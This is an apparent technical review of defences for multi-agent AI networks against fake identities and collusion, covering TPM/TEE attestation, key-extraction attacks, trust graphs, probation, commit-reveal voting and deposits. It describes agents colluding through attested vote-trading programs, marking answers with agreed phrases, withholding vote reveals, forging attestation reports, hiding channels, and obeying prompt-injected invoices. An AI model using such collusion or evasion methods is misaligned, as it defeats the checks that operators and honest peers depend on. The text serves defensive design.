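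*Scrappy* (2023) lets a service limit how often each device uses it without being able to track the device. It works with a TPM, a security token or a smartphone. In principle, a network could use a similar method to accept at most one vote per device in each round without learning which device cast it. An attacker would still need another device for each extra vote, but the network could no longer compare voting records across rounds, which is one of the few ways to notice a bloc.

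### When chips fail

Researchers have extracted keys from security chips in several ways. In 2017, researchers showed that a widely used family of chips generated RSA keys with a hidden pattern, so an attacker with enough computing power could calculate the private key from the public one. In 2019, researchers recovered keys from TPMs by measuring small differences in how long the chips took to sign. In 2024, researchers extracted a key from a popular security token by recording its electromagnetic emissions, which required physical access to the token. Some of the affected products had passed formal security evaluations.

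A flaw that exposes endorsement keys undermines enrolment as well as existing signatures. An attacker who can calculate a chip's private endorsement key can answer the registrar's challenge in software and enrol a key that was never in the chip. Each identity would then require calculating an endorsement key instead of obtaining a device.

Such flaws usually affect a whole product line, so the network needs a way to stop trusting many keys at once. Under Drake's rules, the registry's governing body can declare a maker's evidence unreliable. The affected agents can still operate, but they can no longer claim their hardware tier. Those with a second device from another maker can switch to it. Suppose five of the 20 agents use the affected chip and have no backup. If the network stops counting their votes but still requires 16, the other 15 can't pass anything. A network that relies on hardware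 should decide in advance how its quorum changes when it suspends members.

Drake's rule that each TPM or token can only ever enrol one signing key prevents one device from passing as several. But if that key leaks, updating the chip's software doesn't help, and the operator has to buy another device. The monthly key rotation that Aylward suggests would take about 12 devices a year, or $600 per agent, which makes routine rotation impractical.

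Revoking one agent's key is harder still. In the May version, the registrar could disable a compromised device. The October version leaves this to the agent, which must authorise the change with an active key, so that no authority can switch off an identity as a punishment. But someone who has extracted agent 7's key can authorise changes too, so they could add their own device to agent 7's identity and then disable the original. Agent 7 can guard against this by asking its registrar in advance to make further checks before allowing such changes. The registry stops accepting a key as proof once it's known to have leaked, but without a second device, agent 7 can't regain control of its identity. The other 19 agents therefore need their own list of keys they no longer accept, and a rule for adding to it that five colluders can't block.

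## Remote attestation of the software an agent runs

A signature from agent 7's chip shows that the key is in that chip, but not which software requested the signature. One way to find out is remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a report on the software the machine has loaded.

### One exchange, step by step

The IETF's *RFC 9334* describes the roles in the Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) architecture. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier assesses the evidence and issues a result, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to interact with the attester. For example, a hospital's system might send health records to a computer only if a verifier has found the computer to be in a good state.

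Suppose agent 12 checks what software agent 7's machine is running before sharing a confidential file with agent 7. Agent 7's machine, which has a TPM, is the attester. Agent 12 is the relying party, and a third party is the verifier.

1. The verifier sends agent 7's machine a nonce, so that the machine can't reply with an old report.
2. The machine has been measuring its software since it started. It hashes each component before running it, and the TPM adds the hash to a register: new value = hash(old value, component's hash). No program can set the register to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on every measured component and the order in which they loaded.
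3. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce. This signed report is called a quote.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. It then compares the register values with reference values, which are the values that approved software would produce.
5. The verifier sends agent 12 the result, and agent 12 decides whether to share the file.

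*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) stresses that the verifier must be independent of the attester. If agent 7's operator also ran the verifier, agent 12 would again have to take the operator's word. Even with an independent verifier, agent 12 has to trust the chip's maker.

A TEE can produce a similar report that covers only the code inside it, so an update elsewhere on the machine doesn't change the measurement. The code can generate a signing key inside the TEE and have the processor include a hash of the public key in the report. Peers that have checked the report can then link later votes signed with that key to the attested code, provided the private key never leaves the TEE.

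### Attestation among peers

A peer-to-peer network may have no verifier that every member trusts. Members could verify one another directly, but n members would need n² − n attestations, which is 380 for 20 agents and 39,800 for 200. *Careful Whisper* (Kocaoğullar, Petri and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number by letting members pass on the results. If agents join one at a time and everyone learns of each one before the next joins, each newcomer needs to verify only one member and be verified by one, so 20 agents need about 40 attestations.

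When agents 7 and 12 meet, the protocol works as follows:

1. Their TEEs open an encrypted connection. Each sends its identifier, the attestation methods it supports, and a compact summary of the members it already trusts.
2. If agent 12 doesn't yet trust agent 7, it asks for an attestation. The exchange ends if this fails or the two have no method in common.
3. Agent 12 records what it checked. Agent 7 then sends any entries that seem to be missing from agent 12's list of trusted members.
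4. They swap roles and repeat the process.

An agent can trust a member that is offline, or whose hardware it can't check, if a peer it trusts has verified that member. Records of these verifications can have an expiry date, after which the member must attest again.

The summary is a Bloom filter, which marks a few positions in a row of bits for each entry. It sometimes makes an absent entry look present, with a probability of roughly

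(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

where n is the number of entries, m the number of bits and k the number of positions marked per entry. With the 512 bits and three positions that Kocaoğullar and colleagues used, this is about 0.1% for 20 entries but 33% for 200. Such an error never makes an agent trust the wrong peer, but it can make agent 7 leave out an entry that agent 12 needs. A larger network would need a larger filter.

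Kocaoğullar and colleagues tested the protocol in a simulator, with 20 to 200 members in four kinds of network. In each of 500 rounds, 100 randomly chosen pairs met. Trust spread to nearly all members in most settings, though it levelled off slightly below 90% in some sparse networks. When members relied only on attestations they had checked themselves, trust usually stopped growing at a much lower level. Passing on results also helped when attestations often failed, and trust kept growing even when only 25% of attestations succeeded.

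With 200 members, a simulated round used about 21.5 KiB of data and took 0.158 seconds. The data figure covers only the exchange of lists and assumes 128 bytes per entry, and the time is how long the simulator took to compute the round, so both are a poor guide to the data and time needed on real machines.

Passing on trust makes a broken TEE more dangerous, because its owner can add malicious machines to its list and let the protocol spread them. Kocaoğullar and colleagues propose an extension for gated networks in which each entry carries a signature from the member it describes. This stops the owner of a broken TEE from inventing entries for other members, but the owner can still sign a clean entry for the broken TEE. The extension also brings back a central party, which issues every member's key for each period and can exclude a member by refusing to issue its next key. Because it generates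 the keys, this party could also sign as any member.

### The same software can behave differently

Kocaoğullar and colleagues trust code completely if its attestation succeeds, assuming that the code has no vulnerabilities. An AI agent doesn't meet this assumption, because text it reads can change what it does. The table shows which parts of an agent a verifier could check against a reference value.

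| Part | Possible reference value | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Program around the model | Hash of the code | The data it processes |
| Model | Hash of the weights | Its response to each input |
| System prompt | Hash of the text | Instructions in documents and messages that the agent reads later |
| Tools | Hash of each tool's code | What a tool on someone else's server returns |
| Long-term memory | None that lasts, because the memory changes as the agent works | Anything the agent has stored, including planted instructions |

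A machine can measure a model's weights only if it has them. Many agents send their prompts to an AI company's servers, so their own hardware can measure only the program that sends the prompts. Peers then need an attestation from the company's servers, or have to trust the company about which model replied.

Suppose agent 5 matches every reference value and then reads an invoice containing a planted instruction to approve it. Agent 5 obeys, and a later attestation still matches because its code, weights and system prompt haven't changed. Otsuka and colleagues add that a model can give different outputs even for the same input, so verifying what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. An ordinary program's code spells out how it responds to different inputs, but nobody can yet read a model's response to an unfamiliar text from its weights.

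Requiring all 20 agents to match one set of reference values also means that they all run the same model and tend to make the same mistakes. Approving several different builds would preserve some variety.

Attestation is more informative for small pieces of ordinary code, such as a program that counts votes or signs at most one vote per round. Peers that know the code can predict what it will do, regardless of what the model running alongside it outputs.

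### Attesting actions

Several designs from 2026 check what agents do as well as what they run. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested both kinds of check in a simulated group of organisations whose agents manage student records. The software checks compare an agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions. The action rules forbid, for example, changing another organisation's records or processing a transaction twice. Nguyen and Husain ran most of the 14 attacks 75 times each, using five models, five wordings and three repetitions, and added the defences one at a time.

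| Attack | Stopped with no defences | With identity and software checks | With action rules as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model replaced | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt replaced | 27% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool replaced | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| Transaction replayed | 15% | 15% | 75% |
| Unauthorised change to another organisation's records | 15% | 16% | 71% |
| Prompt injection | 51% | 52% | 52% |
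| Collusion | 31% | 29% | 32% |
| All 14 attacks | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The software checks helped most against the replaced model, which did its job normally and so gave no other sign of the swap. They did not help against prompt injection, because it leaves all three approved versions in place. In the collusion test, a request combined private data from two offices into one profile. A legitimate request can look the same, so ATI only flags such requests in a log for someone to review.

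The overall figure of 84% depends on which attacks Nguyen and Husain chose, and it includes some results they inferred rather than measured. Among the 11 attacks they tested at every stage, the share that was stopped rose from 40% to 80%. The simulation ran in a single process with no security hardware, so the software checks relied on reports from the agent's own host, which could have falsified them. ATI identified approved tools by name and location, so a poisoned tool with the same name and location might have passed. Nguyen and Husain have released a separate package that lets one organisation check signed reports about another's agents, but they didn't test it in the experiments.

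Sokolov starts from action evidence packages, which are signed records of what an agent did, who authorised it and what the outcome was. The agent's own software writes these records, so an operator that has secretly replaced the model can still produce a flawless record. Sokolov proposes that the TPM include a hash of the outcome and a fresh nonce in its quote, which ties the outcome to the measured state of the machine.

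Sokolov tried this in four cases:

- With the expected software and a fresh nonce, the verifier reported the machine as attested.
- With a different model measurement in the register, it reported the machine as contested.
- With an old quote presented for a new nonce, it reported the evidence as expired.
- With a changed outcome under a valid quote, it rejected the evidence.

The test used a simulated TPM, an invented record and a placeholder for the model's hash, so it shows that the protocol can work but not that it is secure on real hardware. The TPM quote also doesn't prove that the model generated the outcome, and rerunning the model can't establish whether it did if its answers vary between runs.

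*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system that monitors agents' actions directly. It is designed for shared supercomputers, where an agent with valid credentials may have been compromised by prompt injection. Each agent has a signed profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use and limits how much data it may send. A monitor records the agent's requests to the operating system and sends a signed report to a central verifier every second. If the agent exceeds its limits, the system can slow it down, suspend it or shut it down. The verifier also raises an alert if one agent writes to a file location that another soon reads, since the two may be using it as a hidden channel.

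On a real machine, AEGIS detected all four attacks in each of three trials, after a median of about half a second. By then the agents had typically sent out 50 to 519 bytes. In a separate controlled comparison, AEGIS again detected all four attacks, while none of the alternatives detected more than two. It also raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions. But Li and colleagues designed the attacks themselves, and four attacks are too few to show how AEGIS would perform against an attacker who knew its limits.

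AEGIS would help an operator notice that its own agent had gone wrong, but it wouldn't expose the coalition of agents 1 to 5. Agent 5 can approve a false invoice using only the files and tools it is allowed to use, and voting is always allowed. AEGIS also assumes that the operating system's kernel, the monitor and the central verifier can be trusted, but in a peer-to-peer network, a colluding operator controls the kernel and the monitor on its own machine.

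### Forged reports

Hardware reports are useful only if nothing but the hardware can sign them. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine can extract the keys that sign its TEE reports.

According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap attack, disclosed in September, required less than $1,000 of equipment. The WireTap researchers extracted a key from a machine with SGX, one of Intel's TEEs, and could then forge reports that Intel's verification software accepted. They demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks. In one case, they used a forged report to join Secret Network's test network and received a secret meant for genuine TEEs.

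TEE.fail, disclosed in October, extended the threat to newer TEEs from Intel and AMD. The researchers say they extracted some attestation keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status" (The Hacker News, 2025). They also used extracted keys to defeat the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors, so an operator could run an AI workload without TEE protection while appearing to have it. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) concludes that the affected TEEs can no longer be trusted once someone has carried out the attack.

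SecurityWeek reports that both companies published advisories, but according to SC Media, neither plans to issue mitigations. Operators therefore can't count on an update to fix the problem.

An outsider would have to get into a guarded data centre and, as Schneier on Security notes, also compromise the operating system's kernel. A peer's operator usually has both kinds of access already. Agent 5's operator could extract the key from its own server, change agent 5's software and keep presenting reports that pass verification. If the network didn't limit enrolments per attestation key, the operator could use the same key to forge reports for 61 machines that don't exist. That would take one server and less than $1,000 of equipment, compared with $3,050 for 61 security devices at $50 each.

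The WireTap paper recommends that TEE networks require further permission before someone can join as a trusted node. A network could, for example, accept only machines in data centres run by companies with no interest in its votes. It would then rely on those companies to keep agents' operators away from the hardware.

### Requiring TEEs from several makers

AIGA requires its highest-risk agents to use two different TEEs, which helps when a flaw affects only one maker. For example, Google found a weakness in February 2025 in how AMD processors verify updates to their built-in code, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk. A second TEE from Intel would not have had that flaw.

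Using both Intel and AMD TEEs helps much less against TEE.fail, which works on both. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of defeating each TEE. If the chances are independent, the chance of defeating both is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If one technique works on both, the chance is close to 5%. The second attack takes more time, but the attacker can reuse the same skills and possibly the same equipment.

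The network must also require valid reports from both TEEs. If it accepts a report from either, an attacker can target the weaker one. Requiring both to sign each vote is practical if they apply the same fixed rules to a single decision by the model. If each runs its own copy of the model, the copies may disagree even when nobody has tampered with them.

Using TEEs from different makers also limits the damage from one flaw. Five captured agents can block a vote, so no more than four of the 20 should depend on the same maker, which requires at least five makers. Kocaoğullar and colleagues name only three as examples of companies with processor TEEs: Intel, AMD and Arm. With three makers, at least seven agents must depend on the same one. A flaw in that maker's TEE could let an attacker block votes, but not pass anything alone if the agents were divided as evenly as possible.

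### Attestation as an aid to collusion

Attestation can also help colluders trust one another. When two agents trade votes, the one that benefits first can then break its promise. If each could prove that it was running software that would keep the promise, the deal would be much safer for both.

*Proof of Collusion*, a forum post, explores a more ambitious version of this idea. It starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did than if both did. Programs that can read each other's source code can still cooperate, because each can make its cooperation depend on a proof that the other will cooperate too. The post argues that future AI systems might use such proofs to collude even if their goals differ. This would undermine safety methods that rely on AI systems to expose flaws in each other's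 arguments. The post warns that its reasoning is not watertight.

Nisan Stiennon, who commented on a draft, points out that an agent could show a peer a cooperative program and then run a different one. Stiennon suggests guarding against this with secure enclaves, checks on the software a machine loads at startup, and audits of chip factories, all of which could support remote attestation.

One reader replied that they doubted the threat was near, because they expected proofs about the behaviour of neural networks to be extremely difficult, and that such proofs would also make AI safety much easier. This is a good objection to the full proposal, but agents 1 and 2 don't need a proof about each other's models to trade votes. Each could check a report that a TEE is running a small program that releases both votes or neither, then submit a signed vote to that program. The agents that attacked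 Hugging Face started signing their messages the day an accidental impersonation caused trouble, so agents may well adopt such tools if they find them useful.

The network can't prevent this by attesting its members' software, because the colluders could run the program on a machine outside the network. But they would face the same risk of forged reports as everyone else. If agent 1's operator owned that machine, the operator could extract the attestation key and use a forged report to persuade agent 2 to give its vote to a program that didn't follow their agreement.

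## Limiting the influence of colluders and false identities

Signatures and hardware reports don't show whether 61 members belong to one party, or whether agents 1 to 5 have made a deal. A network can still limit how much anyone gains from false identities or collusion. Most methods tie an agent's influence to something harder to get than a key, such as the trust of honest members, a deposit or an operator's legal identity.

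### Trust that has to come from honest members

In a trust graph, a link from agent 12 to agent 7 means that agent 12 trusts agent 7, in some systems only up to a stated amount. An attacker can create any number of identities and link them to one another, but only agent 12 can create a link from agent 12.

A reputation score computed from such a graph needs a trusted starting point. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no useful symmetric reputation rule can be Sybil-proof. A rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links and not on which agents are in it. Suppose agent 12 has the highest score of the 20, and an attacker creates 20 false identities that copy every link between the real agents. The copy of agent 12 occupies the same position as agent 12, so a symmetric rule must give both the same score. To avoid this, the network can measure trust outwards from one honest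 agent, or from a few members it has chosen in advance, called seeds.

EigenTrust, a method published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, can use seeds. Each agent divides its trust among its peers according to its experience with them, and the method repeatedly passes trust along the links, so that praise from a trusted agent counts for more. The version in *Deliberative Curation* computes

t(new) = (1 − ε)Cᵀt(old) + εp

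Here t lists every agent's share of the total trust, C gives the fraction of each agent's trust that goes to each peer, p divides trust among the seeds, and ε is the fraction that returns to the seeds at each step. Suppose the attacker's identities trust only one another, and honest agents give them a fraction f of their trust. Once the scores settle, the attacker's share T satisfies

T = (1 − ε)[f(1 − T) + T]

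With f = 2% and ε = 0.2, the attacker's share T is 7.4%. The equation doesn't include the number of identities, so an attacker with 6,000 identities gets no larger a share than one with six. Lowering ε to 0.05 raises the share to 27.5%.

*Deliberative Curation* also claims, too strongly, that with seeds an agent can't gain trust by creating more identities. An attacker with only one agent, which passed all its trust back to honest members, would have a 1.6% share of the trust. Adding one false partner keeps trust circulating between the two and raises their combined share to 7.4%, but adding more identities doesn't raise it further.

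This version is also flawed because an agent with no good experience of anyone spreads its trust evenly over all members. Among 20 honest agents and 61 false ones, it gives about three-quarters of its trust to the attacker. Assigning such an agent's trust to the seeds instead would fix this.

SybilLimit, which Yu and colleagues published in 2008, uses links to decide whom to admit. A member compares random walks through the graph from itself and from the newcomer, and accepts the newcomer only if one of its own walks ends on the same link as one of the newcomer's. Walks from false identities can reach the honest part of the graph only through links that honest members gave the attacker. Yu and colleagues proved that the number of false identities each such link lets in grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. If each link lets in ten, three links let in 30, however many identities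 the attacker creates. Among 20 honest agents, 30 false identities could still block votes, though they couldn't pass anything alone.

The proof assumes that honest members are well connected and give attackers few links. This is plausible for human friendships, which take time to form. An agent that accepts every link request removes the protection by letting attackers form many links.

### AgentValve

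*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies the same idea to payments between AI agents. Each link has a capacity, the amount of money one agent trusts another with. A payment goes through only if the links between buyer and seller have enough spare capacity for it.

Suppose two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to an attacker. The attacker can create thousands of identities and give them $1,000 links to one another, but every payment from an honest agent to any of them has to use one of the two $10 links. Honest agents therefore have at most $20 at risk at any one time.

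When a buyer pays, the system reserves capacity along the route so that another payment can't use it as well. The buyer's feedback then determines what happens:

- **Positive feedback** releases the capacity and adds the amount of the payment to the buyer's direct link to the seller.
- **Neutral feedback**, or none before the deadline, releases the capacity and adds nothing.
- **Negative feedback** destroys the reserved capacity.

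Tests with up to 10,000 false identities confirmed the arithmetic. The amount at risk never exceeded the capacity of the honest agents' links to the attacker. It was 10,000 times as high under two simpler rules, which let the amount grow with the number or value of good reviews. But Zhang and colleagues fixed the links in advance, so the tests don't show how easily an attacker could persuade honest agents to extend more trust.

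An attacker can earn that trust by behaving well. If agent 12 trusts a seller with $10 and is satisfied with ten $10 purchases, its link to the seller grows to $110, and the seller can then take all of it in one payment. A new seller can also buy capacity by paying a non-refundable fee equal to that capacity. A seller that pays $10 and cheats a buyer out of $10 only breaks even, but if the buyer doesn't notice before the deadline, the capacity becomes available again and the seller can take another $10. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their limit applies to the risk at one moment, not to the total loss over time. They also assume that the agents that supply the initial trust are honest.

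Malicious buyers can attack the graph by giving honest sellers negative feedback, which destroys trust between the honest agents along the route. With routes of up to 16 links, each dollar the attacker has paid to honest agents can destroy up to $15 of capacity. On a graph built from real Ethereum transactions, five chosen attackers destroyed an average of at most $3.60 per dollar paid.

The protection also restricts honest users. That graph had 1,055 agents but only 1,628 links, and 44% of sampled payments were larger than the links could carry by any route. On a denser artificial graph, with six links from each of 8,192 agents, the system could carry every sampled payment if it allowed long enough routes. A new network, where agents know least about one another, would have to refuse the most business.

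SumUp, an earlier system that Zhang and colleagues cite, uses trust links to limit votes. If the honest agents' links to the attacker could carry only two votes, 61 false identities would count as two votes. The 20 honest agents would then have 20 of the 22 votes, or about 91%, which is above 75%.

### Newcomers on probation

A network can also give newcomers less influence until they have a track record. Pelto caps a newcomer's trust score at 0.5, or 0.65 if a verified person backs the newcomer. The score decays twice as fast as usual, and the newcomer's attestations get half weight. This probation lasts at least two hours. Pelto argues that an attacker who starts 1,000 agents gets 1,000 newcomers with too little weight to influence the network.

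That is right about full trust, which only the scanners' attestations can confer. In a vote that adds up weights, it is wrong. A thousand half votes are worth 500, and the 20 honest agents have 20. Pelto also discounts an agent's signals according to its trust score T, using the curve

w(T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−5(T − 0.6)))

This gives 0.38 for a newcomer with a score of 0.5 and 0.88 for an agent with a perfect score. With both discounts, a newcomer has a weight of 0.19, but a thousand newcomers still hold 91% of the total weight. Pelto doesn't define a vote in which a proposal needs more than 75% of all weight, but the table assumes one and shows how many false identities an attacker would need against 20 honest agents with perfect scores.

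| Weight of a newcomer | False identities needed to block | False identities needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Full vote | 7 | 61 |
| Half vote | 14 | 121 |
| Half vote and Pelto's score discount | 32 | 280 |

With the discounts, an attack needs to be only a few times larger, though Pelto also requires some resources for each identity. Issuers should give each internet address at most ten entrance challenges per hour, so 1,000 newcomers would need 100 addresses for an hour. Each scan requires 50 to 200 milliseconds of computation. Even at the maximum of five scans a minute, 1,000 agents would keep only about 4 to 17 processor cores busy.

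A cap on the combined weight of all newcomers would work better. If newcomers could hold at most 20% of the total, the 20 established agents would keep at least 80% and could still pass a proposal together. But honest newcomers would share that 20% with the false ones, so ten honest newcomers among 1,000 false ones would have about 1% of the newcomers' share.

Pelto's default settings are also hard on honest newcomers. Without fresh scans, a score of 0.5 falls to 0.4, the quarantine threshold, in under two minutes, and a first clean scan adds less than 0.005. Newcomers need a score of at least 0.7 to graduate, but the cap keeps scores below that during probation, so no one can graduate if the draft is read literally.

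After probation, a network can weight votes by each agent's record. In *Deliberative Curation*, an agent's local score is

r = α / (α + β)

where α and β both start at 1. A vote that matches the final decision adds to α, and one that opposes it adds to β. In a simulation with 100 agents, such weighting raised the share of accepted items that were good by 3.2 percentage points, and by 6.9 points when more of the agents were hostile.

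Colluders can build up a good record too. If each match or mismatch counts as one, agent 5 can vote with the majority on 18 routine proposals and reach 19/20 = 0.95. One dishonest vote against the majority then lowers its score only to 19/21, or about 0.90. If the coalition wins that vote, the score goes up. The simulation partly corrected for this by penalizing more heavily everyone who had approved an item the network later retracted, but somebody had to discover the mistake first.

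### Random attesters and hidden votes

Agents 1 to 5 can vouch for one another only if they can choose whom they assess. Suppose agent 5 needs attestations from three peers. If it chooses them, it picks three accomplices. If the network draws three at random from the other 19 members, the chance that all three are accomplices is

(4 × 3 × 2) / (19 × 18 × 17) = 0.41%

The chance that at least two of the three agents drawn are accomplices is 9.7%, so the network should require all three to approve. It should also record every draw, because an agent that could discard unfavourable draws would have an even chance of getting three accomplices within 168 attempts.

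Drawing attesters at random gives little protection against false identities, because it selects them in proportion to their number. Suppose a network has 20 honest members and 61 false ones. If a false member needs three attesters drawn from the other 80 members, all three will be false 42% of the time. The network therefore has to limit the number of identities before it draws attesters.

The random assignment of judges must be hard to manipulate. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which agents answer a question and then compare one another's answers in pairs. A hash of the network's latest state and an agent's identifier determines which pairs that agent compares, so nobody can predict the assignment before that state is final, and anyone can check it afterwards. Agents may not judge their own answers.

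If all 20 agents take part, 18 of them are allowed to compare agent 5's answer with agent 12's. Four of those 18 are agent 5's accomplices, so they supply 22% of the comparisons on average. Larin and colleagues report that their ranking method answered 85.9% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 68.7% for majority voting by the same models. This is evidence that ranking produces better answers, but it doesn't show that ranking withstands a coalition.

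*Deliberative Curation* does not assign reviewers at random. Any established agent may review any item, so agents 1 to 5 could all volunteer to review agent 5's work. The network also accepts an uncontroversial item without a vote if nobody objects within a few hours. The paper's simulation left out this shortcut and assigned reviewers by a weighted random draw, so its results may overstate how well the specified protocol would resist colluders.

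Commit-reveal voting stops agents from copying one another's votes. It has two stages:

1. Before the deadline, agent 7 publishes a hash of the proposal, its vote, its public key and a random number. The random number is necessary because peers could otherwise hash "yes" and "no" and see which matched.
2. After the deadline, agent 7 publishes the vote and the random number, and its peers check them against the hash.

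Hiding votes was the most valuable part of the protocol in the simulation. With hidden votes, 82.6% of accepted items were good, compared with 74.4% without them. When more agents were hostile, the figures were 80.7% and 72.1%. But the agents were simple scripts, and 10 of the 100 always copied the voter with the highest reputation. The benefit for language models would depend on how often they copy one another when they can see the votes.

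Hiding votes doesn't stop a coalition that has agreed in advance how to vote. Its members can prove their votes to one another early by sharing their random numbers. They can also wait for others to reveal their votes before deciding whether to reveal their own. If 11 honest agents and five colluders have committed to yes, any one of the five can defeat the proposal by staying silent. Larin and colleagues mention a form of encryption that lets a large enough group open messages together. If agents submitted their votes this way, colluders could no longer choose whether to reveal them, but a large enough coalition could read everyone's votes early.

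### Patterns of mutual support

If a network can't prevent collusion, it may be able to detect it in the record. Larin and colleagues look for agents that always rank certain others highly. A simple score for a group would be

M = support from inside the group − support from outside it

where support is the share of comparisons that favour the group's answers over other agents' answers. Suppose agents 1 to 5 make 100 comparisons between an accomplice's answer and an outsider's, and prefer the accomplice's in 90. The other 15 agents make 300 comparisons of the same kind and prefer the group's answers in 150. Then M = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

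Honest agents that agree can get a similar score. If agents 8 to 12 all run one model, and that model is biased towards its own style, they might prefer one another's answers in 80 of 100 comparisons. With the same 50% support from agents outside the group, M = 0.3. Hiding who wrote each answer may help distinguish honest agreement from collusion, because favouritism towards named accomplices should disappear while the bias towards the model's own style would remain. Colluders could still recognise one another's answers if they had agreed on a phrase to mark them.

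Searching for suspicious groups also produces false alarms by chance. Twenty agents can form 15,504 different groups of five. If a test wrongly flags one honest group in a thousand, it will flag about 15.

Pelto tests each pair of agents for collusion. If the weight that agent A gives agent B differs from the network's average by more than two standard deviations, the network reduces the weight of the pair's attestations about each other. A network of 20 agents has 380 such weights, counting each direction separately. If honest weights followed a bell curve, about 17 would differ from the average by that much by chance.

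Large coalitions can escape this test because they shift the average. Suppose colluders give one another full support and everyone else gives the same low support. Five colluders are well over the limit, at 4.2 standard deviations above the average. Nine are barely over it at 2.07, and ten are below it at 1.8.

Pelto's test for Sybil identities flags agents whose scan results are too similar over ten measurements. It sets a limit of 0.95 on cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of the numbers and ignores their size. An agent that scores 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08 on the three measures and one that scores 0.05 on all three have a similarity of 0.99, although the first has about twice as many problems. The test could easily flag two honest agents with steady, unremarkable results, and an attacker could avoid it by varying what each identity submits.

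Suspicious patterns are therefore better grounds for an audit than for punishment.

### Audits and deposits

An audit compares an attestation with outside evidence, such as the warehouse's record of deliveries. If agents put down deposits, the network can make false attestations unprofitable without checking all of them. Let b be what an agent gains from a false attestation, p the chance that the network detects it, and L what the agent then loses. A false attestation pays when

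b > p × L

With b = 10 and L = 200, the two sides are equal at p = 5%, so the network must catch more than one false attestation in 20. If an audit exposes only half of the false attestations it examines, the network must audit more than 10% of all attestations.

An agent can lose its deposit only once, so each lie costs it less on average if it tells many before the first audit. Suppose the deposit is 200 and the network catches 6% of false attestations. A single false attestation earns 10 but costs an average of 12 (0.06 × 200), so it doesn't pay. Ten made before the first audit earn 100. The chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46%, so the expected loss is 92, which is less than the gain. The network could prevent this by limiting how many unaudited attestations a deposit can cover.

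If audits wrongly penalise 1% of honest attestations, honest agents lose an average of 2 per attestation and will stop vouching unless they earn more than that. *Deliberative Curation* doesn't settle how common such mistakes would be. It reports that 3.3% to 6.8% of honest or merely faulty agents received serious sanctions in its simulation, but it also reports that no agent ever received a sanction, so the simulation provides no evidence that penalties deter anyone.

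Disposable identities weaken deterrence by reducing L, the amount an agent loses when caught. If an agent has no deposit and can replace its identity for 3, it loses only 3 when caught, and no amount of auditing can deter it from a lie worth 10. If each identity needs a $50 security device that the network can ban, a lie worth $10 is still profitable unless the network catches more than 20% of such lies. Larin and colleagues require newcomers to answer test questions and build a reputation they can lose. But one capable model can answer the questions for any number of identities, so the attacker spends only computing time and waiting time on each.

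The inequality also assumes that whoever decides to lie cares about the loss, but an agent may not. It may have no memory of earlier penalties, or it may give up its standing to help the group, as some of OpenAI's agents did when they risked failing their own exercises. *Deliberative Curation* therefore has the system enforce sanctions by restricting what an agent can do, whether or not the agent understands why. Deposits don't deter a hijacker, because the hijacker receives b and the victim's operator pays L.

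### Accountable operators

Binding each agent to a legally identified operator makes L harder to escape. An operator that loses its deposit may also face fines or a lawsuit, and can't return under another name as easily as an agent can. The operator may therefore restrict its agents even if they are indifferent to penalties. It can also pause and repair a faulty agent, so under *Deliberative Curation* the network notifies the operator when an agent reaches the higher levels of sanction.

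Binding also lets the network count operators instead of agents. If each operator has one vote, an attacker who openly runs 61 agents against 20 honest operators has one of 21 votes. The attacker would need seven operators that appear independent to block proposals and 61 to pass them. If setting up a company costs $500, blocking proposals would cost $3,500 and passing them $30,500, ten times the price of the same number of $50 devices. The network may be unable to find out who owns companies registered in countries that keep ownership secret.

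Pelto gives agents backed by a verified person a higher starting score, which is a weaker form of binding. This would limit false identities only if each person could back just a few agents, and the draft doesn't cap the number.

One vote per operator does nothing about a deal between five genuine operators, and large companies may treat a fine as a business expense.

Honest operators can lose privacy too. A register that links agents to people can reveal who ran a research agent that exposed a company's misconduct. A network could let operators use pseudonyms and keep their legal names in sealed records. After proof of misconduct, say, three of five independent custodians could open a record together. But three corrupt or legally compelled custodians could expose any operator.

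Whoever checks the legal identities can also exclude people by refusing to register them. Individuals without a company, or operators in countries whose documents the registrar doesn't accept, may have no other way to join. Several competing registrars would reduce this power, but an attacker could then enrol with each under a different name unless the registrars compared records. Comparing records would recreate a central register, even if no single registrar ran it.
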